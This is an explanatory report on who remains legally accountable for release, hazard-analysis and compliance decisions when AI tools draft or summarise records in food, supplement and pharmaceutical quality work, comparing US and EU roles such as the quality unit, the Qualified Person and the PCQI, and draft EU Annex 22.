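# Accountability for Final Decisions When AI Assists Professionals in Quality and Food Safety Work

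## The decisions at issue and how AI came into them

Before a factory ships food, medicine or dietary supplements, trained staff must decide whether the product is safe and whether the plant has followed the law. They rely largely on documents such as production records, laboratory results, investigation reports and safety plans. In roughly the last three years, AI tools have begun to draft and summarise those documents. Each decision still needs an accountable person, meaning the individual or unit that must make or approve it, explain it and answer for it. It is hard to know how much assurance that person's approval provides when software has prepared most of what they read.

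In an invented but ordinary case, a plant makes a powdered nutrition drink, and several thousand tubs from one batch are in the warehouse until the quality manager approves them. The batch record runs to 150 pages, which an AI tool has summarized in one. The summary lists laboratory results within limits and one irregularity, a mixer that stopped four minutes early, which it marks as having "no impact on product". If the early stop left the vitamin D unevenly mixed, some tubs contain far too much of it and others hardly any. The manager has both the summary and the full record, and must decide whether to sign.

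### GMP and HACCP

Testing the tubs would be of limited help. The US Food and Drug Administration's explanation for the public, *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, gives the example of a drug maker that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, because testing destroys the tablets. If one tablet in a thousand is defective, the batch contains 2,000 defective tablets, but a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about nine times in ten.

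Regulators address that problem through Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), a body of binding rules on how a factory makes, controls and documents its products, including staff training, equipment calibration and the investigation of anything that goes wrong. US drug rules call it CGMP, with a C for "current", because firms must keep their methods up to date. Equipment that was state of the art 20 years ago may now be inadequate. If a company breaks these rules, US law treats its drugs as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drugs themselves.

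Food makers work under GMP too, and many also use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a method for finding the hazards in a food and controlling them during production. Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), the reference text of the international food standards body, sets out seven principles for the method. A team lists the hazards and decides which ones matter, finds the steps where control is essential (the critical control points), and sets a measurable limit for each. Staff monitor those steps, follow a prepared plan when a reading misses the limit, check that the whole system works, and keep records of all of it. In a plant that cooks beef patties, the oven would be a critical control point and the limit a minimum temperature at the centre of the patty. FDA's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), written by a US government advisory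 committee, treats GMP as the foundation and HACCP as a narrower system built on it that covers only safety.

Under both systems, people are expected to judge a product mainly by how the plant made it rather than by testing the finished product, and the record is the evidence of how it was made. A tool that condenses a batch record saves the manager some reading, but it also changes which evidence the manager sees.

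### Three kinds of decision

The manager's choice to release, reject, rework or hold the tubs is called a disposition. Most dispositions are routine. The hard ones tend to follow a deviation, which is a recorded departure from a procedure, limit or specification. Here, the deviation is the four missing minutes of mixing. (Codex Alimentarius uses the word a little more narrowly, for a missed critical limit or a hygiene procedure that staff did not follow.) Somebody has to find out why the mixer stopped and whether the vitamin D is evenly spread, then decide what should happen to the batch.

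The repairs that follow such an investigation are called corrective and preventive action (CAPA). Replacing this mixer's faulty timer is corrective, and checking the same timer on the plant's other mixers is preventive. If the timer was not the cause, both are wasted effort and the next batch may have the same problem.

Hazard analysis happens much earlier, before any batch is made. The FDA guidelines describe two stages. In the first, which is close to a brainstorm, the team reviews the ingredients, the equipment, each step of the process and the likely consumers, and lists whatever could cause illness or injury. In the second, it assesses the severity and likelihood of each hazard and decides which ones the plan must control. These decisions depend on the site. Metal fragments may be a significant hazard in one factory and a negligible one in another that makes the same food, because the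 second has different equipment or maintains it better. A mistake in the analysis can affect more than one batch, since a plan that omits a hazard will fail "regardless of how well it is followed".

A compliance decision depends on what a rule requires and whether the site does it. If the drink plant starts buying a soy ingredient, someone must work out which allergen rules now apply, then check whether the storage, the labels and the cleaning between products satisfy them. The first task is mostly reading, and a language model can read a lot of text quickly. The second requires finding out what people actually do on the night shift, which may differ from the written procedure.

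### The tools

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Claude are the most familiar and least specialised tools. They will draft a procedure or explain a regulation for anyone who asks, but their answers aren't based on the plant's own records unless the user supplies them. Matt Henderson of the meat company Land O'Frost described everyday use of this kind in *Optimization, Not Automation*, published by the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT), a professional society. A food safety manager enters a prompt and gets training material, or a draft standard operating procedure (SOP), that used to take much longer to produce.

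Other assistants are built into the software where companies already keep their quality records and safety plans. FoodReady's sales page, *AI HACCP builder that writes your food safety plan in minutes*, describes one of them. The customer describes a product and a process, and the software drafts a hazard analysis from a library of hazards, applies a decision tree to flag likely critical control points, and proposes limits and corrective actions. The customer reviews the draft with certified specialists and approves it. FoodReady says this saves about 70% of the time needed to build a plan, but cites no supporting study.

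Classifiers do a narrower job, sorting inputs into categories such as clean or contaminated carcasses, or normal or odd temperature traces. Patruno (2026) spoke on behalf of Europe's meat processors to a discussion group of the European Food Safety Authority. His talk, *False Negatives, Real Consequences*, described camera inspection at line speed as already established in processing plants, and the prediction of pathogen risk as new and not yet in large-scale use. He said 38% of EU meat processors use AI for food safety, but gave no clear source for the number.

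AI predictions can create awkward decisions that professionals would not otherwise face. IFT's *Can AI Improve Food Safety?* opens with a plant making ready-to-eat food, where an algorithm has analyzed a year of swab results and flagged conditions that in the past accompanied *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill. No swab is positive, and the product meets every specification. Asked whether he would stop the line, Jeff Varcoe, who heads quality assurance and food safety at J.M. Smucker, said, "It depends." He wants companies to settle in advance what this kind of warning should trigger, such as extra sampling or a heavier clean. The warning is also weaker than it may look. In IFT's *Beyond the AI Hype*, the consultant Willette Crawford, who helped write US food safety rules while at the FDA, explains that these systems pick up signals that may correlate with risk and do not detect pathogens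 themselves.

The newest tools are agents, which carry out a chain of steps by themselves, such as opening records, filling in forms and passing work along. Veeva (2025), which sells software to drug companies, announced that its quality applications would get agents in 2026, with direct access to the data, documents and workflows inside them. Somebody has to copy a chatbot's draft into the quality system, but an agent may write its draft there directly.

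### What food safety staff use them for

Ferguson surveyed 141 people for *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety*, published in the June/July 2026 issue of *Food Safety Magazine*. Just over half worked in the United States, more than half were food safety or quality specialists, and about half came from companies with 100 employees or fewer. Of the respondents, 41% said their organisation used AI or machine learning in food safety or manufacturing, and 59% said it did not.

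The 59% figure overstates how many plants don't use AI. Several people who answered "no" then described using chatbots themselves for research or to keep up with changes in standards. Others called their use purely personal but said it included supplier documents and draft SOPs. Most answers were about language tools, and only a minority mentioned cameras, insect monitors or other systems built into equipment.

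Ferguson sorted the tasks into four groups: drafting documents (HACCP plans, SOPs, manuals, audit questions); getting help with hazard analysis and with developing and validating food safety plans; summarising laboratory and environmental data; and looking up legislation and checking how to interpret it. He gave no percentage for any single task, so the share of users who have tried hazard analysis with AI is unknown. At least one user has relied heavily on AI for this work, and described using it "like a member of the HACCP team. In fact, the only member." Under the FDA guidelines, the HACCP team should be drawn from engineering, production, sanitation, quality assurance and food microbiology.

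Among those using AI, about 48% had done so for less than six months, 29% for six months to a year and 24% for one to three years. This is a small group, fewer than 60 people if the 41% is the base. About two-thirds of those who answered the question reported a measurable improvement, and nearly all of them meant time saved. One laboratory had cut the time it took to detect abnormal results from at least half a day to under an hour, and another respondent had cut the time spent tabulating inspection records from about 20 hours a month to minutes. Ferguson found hints of safer food but very little hard data. Around 71% said they felt able to trust AI output, though many added that they check it first. Ferguson also disclosed that an AI tool, Perplexity, had drafted the column, and that he always has to verify such drafts because the tool still makes errors.

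There is less data for medicines. ZenQMS's *Quality Management Industry Report*, a software vendor's survey of life-sciences quality teams, found that 60% were using AI or open to using it, and 80% had at least one major concern about it.

### The principle, and four things it can mean

Most practitioners offer the rule that AI "can assist the person doing the work" but "cannot replace the person accountable for the outcome", as Akhila Gaddam put it in *AI in Food Safety and GMP Systems* (*Food Safety Magazine*, August/September 2026). Gaddam, who oversees quality and regulatory compliance for a supplement manufacturer, would treat whatever a tool produces as a draft until somebody has reviewed it against the source data, the current requirements and the actual process. A useful draft can still mislead. A tool may find that similar deviations keep occurring on the same line, which shows an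 investigator where to look but does not establish the cause. A team that accepts the pattern too quickly can end up with a CAPA that fixes nothing. Similarly, a supplier's file can be complete while the material still needs a closer look because of where it comes from or how the plant will use it.

Arora applied the same rule to medicines in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Upskilling Is Now a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) Capability*, a post on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE. He wrote that AI may help draft the account of a deviation but "cannot own the investigation". He cited an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, in which the FDA criticised the firm for using AI-created documents without adequate review by its quality staff.

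The experts IFT interviewed agree, some more strictly than others. Hal King, a consultant and former head of food safety at the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, said he knew of no business that lets AI output even inform a final decision like the *Listeria* one, and that none should. Ferguson's respondent with the one-member HACCP team suggests that practice is looser than King believes. Varcoe and Henderson are happy to let the tool inform them as long as a person decides, which people in the field call human-in-the-loop. All of this is professional opinion, and none of the experts gave data on how often the person catches the tool's mistakes.

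They also differ on who is responsible. Henderson told IFT that responsibility "still relies on an individual", while Crawford said it ultimately sits with the organisation. Both can be right, because "responsible" has several meanings, and different meanings can apply to different parties when a batch goes wrong.

In the example of the tubs, the AI tool's task was to condense 150 pages into one. A junior colleague could have done the same, and nobody would say that the junior had released the batch. The manager made the decision by accepting that the short mixing time did no harm and signing. If the company had instead set its software to close any mixing deviation of under five minutes automatically, whoever approved that setting would have made the real decision months earlier, perhaps without considering vitamin D.

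Accountability starts when someone asks for reasons. When an inspector asks six months later why four minutes did not matter, the manager has to answer from the mixing data and the laboratory results. An auditor cannot accept "the model said so", as Patruno put it. This applies whether the manager read all 150 pages or only the summary.

Liability, the exposure to legal penalties or claims for damages, is decided on different grounds. Say a customer falls ill from a tub with too much vitamin D and sues. Bill Marler, a lawyer who litigates food poisoning cases, explained in IFT's *Accountability Doesn't Change* that US law holds a food manufacturer strictly liable. He has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, regardless of whether the company was careful or used AI. The company can therefore lose the case even if its manager checked every page. A manager who signed without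 reading may still have to answer for that, even if the batch hurt nobody.

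## Who the law makes responsible

The legal position of the drink plant's manager depends on what the company is selling and where. If the powder is a medicine in the United States, a quality unit, which may be one person or a whole department, has the authority to approve or reject the batch. If it is a medicine in the EU, an individual with a specified university education must certify the batch. If it is a dietary supplement in the United States, somebody the company has designated for quality control must decide what the four missing minutes mean, and sign. If it is an ordinary food, the general rules in the United States and the EU don't require a particular person to release it. The business is responsible, and US law also requires a trained individual for the safety plan.

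Most of these rules are much older than today's AI tools. The US drug rules, for example, date from 1978. The provisions that create the roles don't mention AI, so whether software could hold a role depends on that role's duties and required qualifications.

### The quality unit in a US drug plant

The central provision is 21 CFR 211.22, in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, the US government's online text of the drug GMP rules. It gives a "quality control unit" (the older name for the quality unit) the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under 211.192, set out in eCFR's *Production record review*,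 it must review and approve all production and control records before the batch goes out.

A firm has wide freedom to decide who makes up its quality control unit. The eCFR defines the unit as "any person or organizational element designated by the firm" to be responsible for quality control. That may be one quality manager at a small manufacturer or a department with dozens of reviewers at a large one, and the regulation does not specify which of them decides about a particular batch. The firm must put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow what it has written, and FDA inspectors check this. *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations*, from the European training organisation ECA Academy, describes a warning letter in which the FDA expected written procedures to show the unit's "authority" to review and approve work that affects product quality.

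Rule 211.25 requires each person engaged in making, packing or holding a drug to have education, training and experience, "or any combination thereof", sufficient for the assigned job. It does not require a particular degree or number of years. Training must cover the particular operations the employee performs and continue for as long as they perform them. If a reviewer's job becomes checking AI summaries against batch records, the natural reading is that the reviewer needs training in that task and that a general course on GMP would not be enough.

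The unit cannot delegate an approval, but much of the work behind it can come from outside the unit. Production staff write the batch record, and the laboratory tests the samples. Consultants may advise if they have enough education, training and experience in the subject, and the firm must keep a record of each consultant's name, address, qualifications and type of service.

### The Qualified Person in the EU

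European medicines law relies on an individual, the Qualified Person (QP). Directive 2001/83/EC (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2019) requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The standard route to qualifying is a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, including microbiology, toxicology and pharmaceutical technology. Candidates also need two years of practical experience in testing medicines at authorised manufacturers, though one year is enough with a five-year degree and six months with a six-year degree.

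The QP must ensure that the plant made and checked each batch in line with the law and with the marketing authorisation, the licence to sell that medicine. The QP certifies this in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. These duties apply "without prejudice to" the QP's relationship with the manufacturer, so being an employee does not lessen them. The manufacturer must give the QP the facilities to do the job and inform the authorities at once if it replaces the QP unexpectedly. Member States may allow a QP to be temporarily suspended as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. An American quality manager can lose a job over a bad release but has no comparable legal status that a regulator could suspend.

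ECA Academy's *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* identifies Annex 16 of the EU GMP guide as the text on batch certification and release. Because no QP can personally check everything behind a batch, the annex divides the work. The QP must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in the register. The QP must also make sure that a much longer list of matters is in order, including the supply chain, the test results and the state of any investigations, but may delegate these tasks to trained staff or third parties.

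A Qualified Person (QP) may rely on the company's quality system if they have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified, but they must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for. In practice, QPs certify batches from factories they seldom visit, using other people's audits and test reports. An AI summary would be another intermediary between the QP and the factory, and the QP would need grounds for trusting it, as they do for an outside auditor.

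The EU has just rewritten this law. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enters into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028. The 2001 directive governs QPs until then. The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the duty to certify each batch almost word for word. The degree requirements move to an annex, but ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* says this brings no "real relief".

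Some of the other changes make the role more demanding. The text requires a QP "residing and operating in the Union", whose practical experience suits the types of product they certify. If an authority suspends a QP, the suspension covers all the manufacturing authorisations concerned. The text provides for decentralised manufacturing, in which a central site oversees smaller sites that make or test the medicine elsewhere. The central site's QP is responsible for supervising the smaller sites, and the resources available must be "commensurate with the number of decentralised sites and their activity". One QP may then have many more records to review, which would make summarising tools more attractive.

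### Quality control personnel for supplements

US supplement makers follow 21 CFR Part 111, which borrows from the drug rules and is more precise about who decides. A company may designate any person or group, inside or outside the organisation, as its quality control personnel, but must identify them. Each needs the education, training or experience for the work, and anyone who also has another job in the plant must keep the two sets of duties separate. The owner of a five-person company can therefore both mix a batch and approve it.

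Subpart F requires quality control personnel to approve or reject processes, specifications, procedures and tests, and any deviation from them that may affect the supplement's identity, purity, strength or composition. They must also approve or reject finished batches for release. When a batch departs from its master manufacturing record (the product's standing recipe and instructions), they must carry out a "material review" and make a disposition decision. If the drink powder is a supplement and its instructions specify the mixing time, stopping the mixing early requires a review. The reviewers could consider an AI tool's conclusion of "no impact on product", but it could not replace the review.

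Whoever conducts that review and makes the decision must sign the record, as must any qualified individual who supplied relevant information. A process engineer who advises that the vitamin D will still be evenly spread must therefore sign too. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the rule requires no signature for it, and an inspector will see only the reviewer's conclusion unless the reviewer notes the source.

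### The PCQI, who prepares the plan, and the owner, who signs it

Most US food plants come under 21 CFR Part 117, which requires a written food safety plan based on a hazard analysis and on preventive controls, such as cooking or allergen cleaning, that limit hazards. A preventive controls qualified individual (PCQI) must prepare the plan or oversee its preparation. Under the definition quoted in Food Safety Magazine, a person can qualify by completing training at least equivalent to a standard curriculum the FDA recognises, or by being "otherwise qualified through job experience to develop and apply a food safety system". There is no compulsory exam or licence. The PCQI need not be an employee, so a small bakery can hire one from outside.

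Section 117.180 requires a PCQI to do or oversee each task it lists. The parallel animal-food rule, as given in LegalFix's *Requirements applicable to a preventive controls qualified individual and a qualified auditor*, uses the words "must do or oversee". The tasks include preparing the plan, validating the controls (obtaining evidence that they work), reviewing records and reanalysing the plan. If the plant wants to validate a control later than the first 90 days of production, the PCQI must also do or oversee the written justification. The PCQI can therefore leave any listed task to others, but must oversee it.

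Summaries of the rule tend to overstate the PCQI's role. Penn State Extension's *What is a Preventive Controls Qualified Individual?* and NC State Extension's *Preventive Controls Rules FAQs* (2017) describe a PCQI as someone who develops and implements the plan. The regulation makes the owner, operator or agent in charge of the facility responsible for implementing it. Under 117.310, that party must also sign and date the plan when it is first complete and whenever it changes. The PCQI doesn't have to sign it unless the two are the same person.

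This separates expertise from authority. The PCQI may know that the metal detector is in the wrong place but have no budget to move it. The owner, who has the budget, may never have read a hazard analysis. The signature commits the person who can spend the money, but it is poor evidence that anyone with training thought about the hazards. In a plant that bought its plan from a software supplier, the signature may be the only thing a person added to the document.

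The law also does not require the PCQI to approve each batch before release. According to Food Safety Tech, a trade publication, the period for reviewing monitoring and corrective action records is seven working days after they are created, and by then the food may be in the shops. For a drug, the quality unit must complete its review before release. Many managers of ordinary food plants still hold every batch until the paperwork is complete, but company policy or a customer requires this, not the law.

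### The trained individual in US meat plants

The US Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry plants, and its HACCP rules are stricter about who may write a plan. Under 9 CFR 417.7, only someone who has completed a course in applying the seven HACCP principles to meat or poultry processing may develop, reassess or modify a plan. The course must cover developing a plan for a specific product and reviewing records. Job experience alone can qualify someone as a PCQI, but it cannot replace this course. The trained person does not have to be an employee of the company.

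The rule also requires the trained individual to perform the work, with no equivalent of "oversee". But it allows development to include "adapting a generic model that is appropriate for the specific product", and the department has published such models for plants to start from. An AI draft looks a lot like a generic model with the blanks filled in, so the text seems to permit the trained individual to adapt one to the plant. It is much harder to argue that the individual developed the plan if the software does the adapting and the individual only reads the result.

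Again, someone else may sign the plan. The "responsible establishment individual" signs and dates it, which signifies that the establishment accepts the plan and will implement it. Before shipping, the establishment must review the product's production records, preferably using someone with the HACCP training who did not write them.

### The food business operator in the EU and the Codex team

EU food law has no counterpart to the QP. Regulation 178/2002, the general food law, places the duty on the food business operator, which it defines as the natural or legal persons responsible for meeting food law within the business under their control. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in its own name. The operator must ensure and verify that its food satisfies the law. Regulation 852/2004 also requires operators to set up and maintain permanent procedures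 based on HACCP and to show the authorities that they have done so.

An annex to the second regulation requires the operator to ensure that those responsible for developing and maintaining the HACCP procedures have received adequate training in applying the principles. The regulation does not specify a course length, a certificate or a job title. A dairy with 2,000 employees and a man who makes cheese in a converted garage have the same legal role, and each decides internally who will develop and maintain the procedures.

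The Codex Alimentarius, which many countries use as a model but which does not bind companies directly, also places responsibility on the operator. Its HACCP guidance recommends a team with knowledge from different parts of the operation, such as production, maintenance, quality control and cleaning. A business that lacks this expertise can turn to trade associations, independent experts, authorities and published guides. Under Codex, one well-trained person with access to such guidance may be able to manage alone, and a business may use a generic plan if it tailors the plan to its own operation.

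### Individual, unit or business

Side by side, the roles differ most in who holds them and in how much the holder must do in person.

| Role and source | Who holds it | What the holder must do | What others may do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality unit, US drugs (21 CFR 211.22, 211.25) | A person or department the firm designates | Approve or reject materials, procedures and batches; review records | Produce, test, investigate, advise | Education, training and experience, in any combination, for the assigned job |
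| Qualified Person, EU medicines (Directive 2001/83/EC, Articles 48–52; Annex 16) | A named individual | Certify each batch in a register | Most of the checks behind the certificate | University course, usually four years or more, and up to two years' practical experience |
| Quality control personnel, US supplements (21 CFR 111) | Persons or a group the firm designates; an individual signs each material review | Approve or reject batches and deviations; make disposition decisions | Supply information, and sign for it | Education, training or experience |
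| PCQI, US food (21 CFR 117.3, 117.126, 117.180) | One or more individuals, employed or hired | Do or oversee the plan, validation, records review and reanalysis | Any of these tasks, if the PCQI oversees it | Recognised training or equivalent job experience |
| Owner, operator or agent in charge, US food (21 CFR 117.310) | Whoever runs the facility | Sign and date the plan; implement it | Prepare the plan, under a PCQI | None specified for signing |
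| HACCP-trained individual, US meat and poultry (9 CFR 417.7) | An individual, employed or hired | Develop, reassess and modify the HACCP plan | Provide a generic model; sign for the establishment | A HACCP course for meat or poultry |
| Food business operator, EU food (Regulations 178/2002 and 852/2004) | A natural or legal person, usually a company | Ensure and verify that food meets the law; maintain HACCP procedures | All the practical work | Adequate HACCP training for those responsible for the procedures |
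| HACCP team, Codex (guidance) | Staff from several disciplines, or one trained individual | Develop the HACCP system | Advise; provide guides and generic plans | Appropriate knowledge and expertise |

Making one person responsible gives inspectors someone to question, and gives that person a legal reason to refuse when the sales department wants a batch released quickly. But the QP still depends on the company for a salary and has limited time to read.

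A unit has more people to do the work and can continue when its head is ill. Its weakness is that several reviewers can each check part of a record without anyone judging the whole, and AI could make that worse. Suppose one reviewer checks the summary, another checks the laboratory results, and a third clicks "approve" because the first two did. The unit has approved the batch in the legal sense, but it may be hard to find anyone who decided that the four minutes didn't matter.

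Putting the duty on the business alone is useful because a company can't shift it to a junior employee or a software supplier. But the law doesn't say who inside the company should carry it out. If a food business never decides who approves its hazard analysis, the AI draft may become the plan by default because everyone assumes someone else has checked it.

An individual's duties are in addition to the company's. A manufacturer with a QP must still follow GMP, and a PCQI's work does not relieve the owner of responsibility. In US food law, Crawford's view that the organisation is responsible is closer to the regulation, which places most of its duties on whoever runs the facility. Henderson's view that an individual is responsible would fairly describe a QP.

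### Whether a machine could hold one of these roles

A language model cannot be a Qualified Person (QP) because it has no university diploma or two years of practical experience in an authorised factory, and it cannot reside in the EU. It could not face disciplinary proceedings either.

The PCQI rule also appears to require a human being. A company might argue that a model "trained" on the standard curriculum has the equivalent knowledge, and the model could probably pass a test on the material, but the role is for a "qualified individual", which Part 117 defines as a person with the necessary education, training or experience. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines "person" to include an individual, partnership, corporation or association. Software is not on that list, and because the list separates "individual" from organisations, the word most naturally means a human being. The meat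 rule also uses "individual", and 852/2004 requires training for "those responsible" for the HACCP procedures, who work for an operator that must itself be a natural or legal person.

US drug law leaves the most room to argue that a firm could designate an AI agent as its quality unit, since the unit may be an "organizational element", but the surrounding rules make that argument very weak. Rule 211.25 requires an adequate number of qualified personnel to perform and supervise the work. Rule 211.68 treats computers separately, as equipment. A firm may use them for any function they perform satisfactorily, but it must check them under a written programme and verify that their inputs and outputs are accurate.

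The same rule lets automated equipment replace one of two people in a few listed cases. Some production steps, such as weighing out ingredients, normally need one person to do the work and another to check it. If equipment does the work, the rule requires only one person, who checks that it was done properly. The listed cases do not include the unit's power to approve or reject a batch.

The wording does leave firms some scope to reduce human review, though, because under 211.68 the amount of checking depends on "the complexity and reliability of the computer or related system". A firm could argue that its AI has proved reliable enough for a reviewer to check only a small sample of its output. The quality unit would still approve every batch but do very little. This is a more realistic threat to the unit's role than an attempt to put an AI in charge of it.

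The EU reform may let companies try new technologies under close supervision in "regulatory sandboxes". The ECA Academy lists "AI-driven QC release" among the possible uses and notes that the legislation does not specify any changes to GMP for the sandboxes. Quality control release generally means deciding that laboratory results are acceptable, which is narrower than the QP's certification of the whole batch. Under the reform, a human professional still issues that certificate.

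All these qualifications describe what a person knows when they take the job, but they are much less useful for telling whether the person applied that knowledge in a particular case. A QP with a pharmacy degree and ten years' experience can certify a batch after reading one page, and the register entry will look the same as if they had read 150.

### What "oversee" can mean when software writes first

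Part 117 doesn't define "oversee". The FDA wrote the rule for plants where a PCQI supervised other people, perhaps a production manager drafting the process description and a microbiologist advising on *Salmonella*. The PCQI could ask either of them why they had left something out. FoodReady advertises a draft in minutes, so there is little preparation work for a PCQI to supervise in the ordinary sense.

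Section 117.126 requires a PCQI to oversee the plan's *preparation*, which takes more than reading the finished draft, finding nothing wrong and passing it to the owner to sign. The loosest reading would accept that as oversight, and it is understandable because people often call reviewing a subordinate's report "overseeing" it. But a PCQI who first sees the plan when it is complete was not overseeing the work when the decisions about which hazards to include were made.

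On a reading closer to the text, the PCQI would be involved before and during the drafting. In the drink plant, the PCQI would enter into the software that the night shift runs a milk-based product on the same line, that the metal detector is upstream of the filling machine, and that some customers give the powder to elderly relatives. The PCQI would also review each hazard dismissed in the draft and decide whether the reason for dismissing it holds in this plant. Even if the software produces every sentence of the plan, the PCQI will still have overseen it, because the facts and the final judgments came from someone who knows the site.

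The PCQI must also do or oversee the validation, which provides a check on the preparation. A proposed cooking temperature, for example, needs evidence that it kills the relevant bacteria in this product, and a PCQI who can't explain where the temperature came from will have trouble showing that it works. Supervisors have always had to question people's work this way, but a junior colleague who guessed a number will often admit it, whereas a chatbot may cite a plausible source that does not exist.

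Software suppliers complicate this by offering their own specialists. A PCQI need not work for the facility, so a supplier's specialist with the right training could lawfully fill the role, and the plant might not need its own PCQI for the plan. The specialist would then have to learn enough about the plant to oversee its plan, which is difficult to do in a half-hour video call. If the plant's manager is the PCQI and the specialist only advises, the manager has to understand the plan well enough to disagree with the specialist. The two should agree on which of them is the PCQI before the work starts, because otherwise each may assume the other's review is the one that counts.

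Ferguson's respondent, who called AI the "only member" of the HACCP team, may not have broken any US rule, because Part 117 does not require a team. If the respondent is a PCQI and directed the plan's preparation, the arrangement is lawful, though it lacks the range of expertise that Codex and the FDA's guidelines recommend. If nobody with the necessary training or experience prepared the plan or oversaw its preparation, the plant violates Part 117 even if every hazard in the plan is correct.

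## What AI may do and what it may not decide

People must hold the roles defined in law, but the rules that create those roles barely address how much of the preparation may be left to software. Practitioners and regulators have proposed three ways to set that limit. Gaddam sets it by task. European medicines inspectors have drafted a rule that sets it mainly by the type of model. The FDA has drafted guidance that sets it by how much a decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. None of the three is binding yet, and only Gaddam's covers food and supplements.

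### By task

Gaddam mostly recommends using AI to sort and compare documents. A tool can compare an SOP with related procedures and flag contradictions, or write the first draft of a new one. It can check a supplier's file for missing or expired documents, search old records for deviations that resemble a new one, and run a mock audit against criteria the company supplies. She also suggests using AI to prepare training summaries based on approved SOPs, checklists for internal audits, and trend analysis for management reviews.

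She then says AI should not make the final decision on hazard analysis, preventive controls, product release, product rejection, root cause, supplier approval or the interpretation of regulations. Several of these decisions are the next step after a task she recommends for AI. For example, approving a supplier follows organising its file.

Her main reason is that the tool lacks information about the specific plant. When a company updates its allergen procedure, AI can flag that supplier controls, receiving checks, cleaning, labels and training may all need review. But it may lack the context that explains an odd-looking step, such as a past deviation or a customer's demand, and a draft without that step may well read better than the original. She also worries about consistency, since a small change in the prompt can produce a different answer and GMP relies on repeatable work.

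Gaddam would not rely on any output that nobody can trace to a reliable source, including many summaries of regulations, which can be worded confidently even when they are out of date. If the drink plant's quality manager asks a chatbot which allergen rules apply to its new soy ingredient, the manager can use the answer to decide where to look but still has to read the rule. Gaddam also wants companies to settle which tools staff may use, and for what information, before anyone pastes in a formula or a supplier's confidential specification.

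A small plant could put both lists on one page, and staff could follow them without knowing how the tool works. But reserving the "final" decision for a person doesn't ensure that the person reviews the evidence. If the drink plant's manager signs without opening the batch record, the company has followed the list, but the software's output has still determined the outcome.

Describing the task more narrowly helps a little. Drapeau (2026), a consultant to drug makers, compares two tasks that a company might both call "deviation management" in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. The first is retrieving and summarising closed deviations that may be related, for a human investigator, and the second is determining the probable root cause from the same records. The same model may do both, but evidence that it retrieves records well is not evidence that it can find causes.

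### By type of model

*Annex 22*, published as a draft in July 2025, is a proposed addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide for medicines. It supplements Annex 11, the existing text on computerised systems. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, while the FDA and the UK regulator observed.

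The draft applies to a "critical GMP application", meaning a use with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are both static and deterministic in such uses. A static model does not change while in use. If a camera system kept learning from each day's tablets, Monday's test results would no longer describe the system running on Friday. A deterministic model gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Chatbots generally don't, because they pick each word at random, with some words more probable than others.

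According to the draft, generative AI and large language models therefore "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for non-critical work, as long as adequately qualified and trained people are always responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. The draft calls this human-in-the-loop.

Even for a static, deterministic model, an expert in the process must describe the model's intended use, including the rare cases it may encounter, and set the required performance before testing begins. The company must test the model on data not used to build it, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Where a prediction is very uncertain, the company should consider having the model mark it "undecided". If the model, the system or the process later changes, the company must assess whether to test again.

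One of these requirements, to test relevant subgroups separately, addresses a mistake that consultant Sachin Bhandari found at a client. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, he describes a tool that classified deviations by risk and sent each classification to the quality team for approval. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where reports did not contain words such as "sterile", it rated every deviation medium or low, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved the ratings because each one looked plausible. Draft Annex 22 gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup, and a test on the packaging site's records would probably have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the tool.

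The boundary is less clear than the two technical terms suggest, because much depends on what counts as "direct" impact. Suppose the drink powder is a medicine in the EU and a language model writes the one-page summary. If the Qualified Person (QP) uses the summary as a guide to the record and then reads the record, the impact is arguably indirect. If the QP relies on the summary's line about the mixer, the impact is hard to call indirect. The draft gives predicting or classifying data as examples of critical use and does not mention summaries. A company therefore has to ask what people do with the output, which is much the same question that Gaddam's lists raise.

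Determinism is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. A developer can make a language model's answers much more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate, by freezing the model and setting it to always choose the most likely next word, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

### Machines that accept and reject

The draft twice gives the example of a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject". IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a position paper from the international drug industry federation, describes such a use. Some jurisdictions require manufacturers to inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine. Manual inspection is slow, and older automated systems reject many good containers. Cameras with deep learning can reduce those false rejections.

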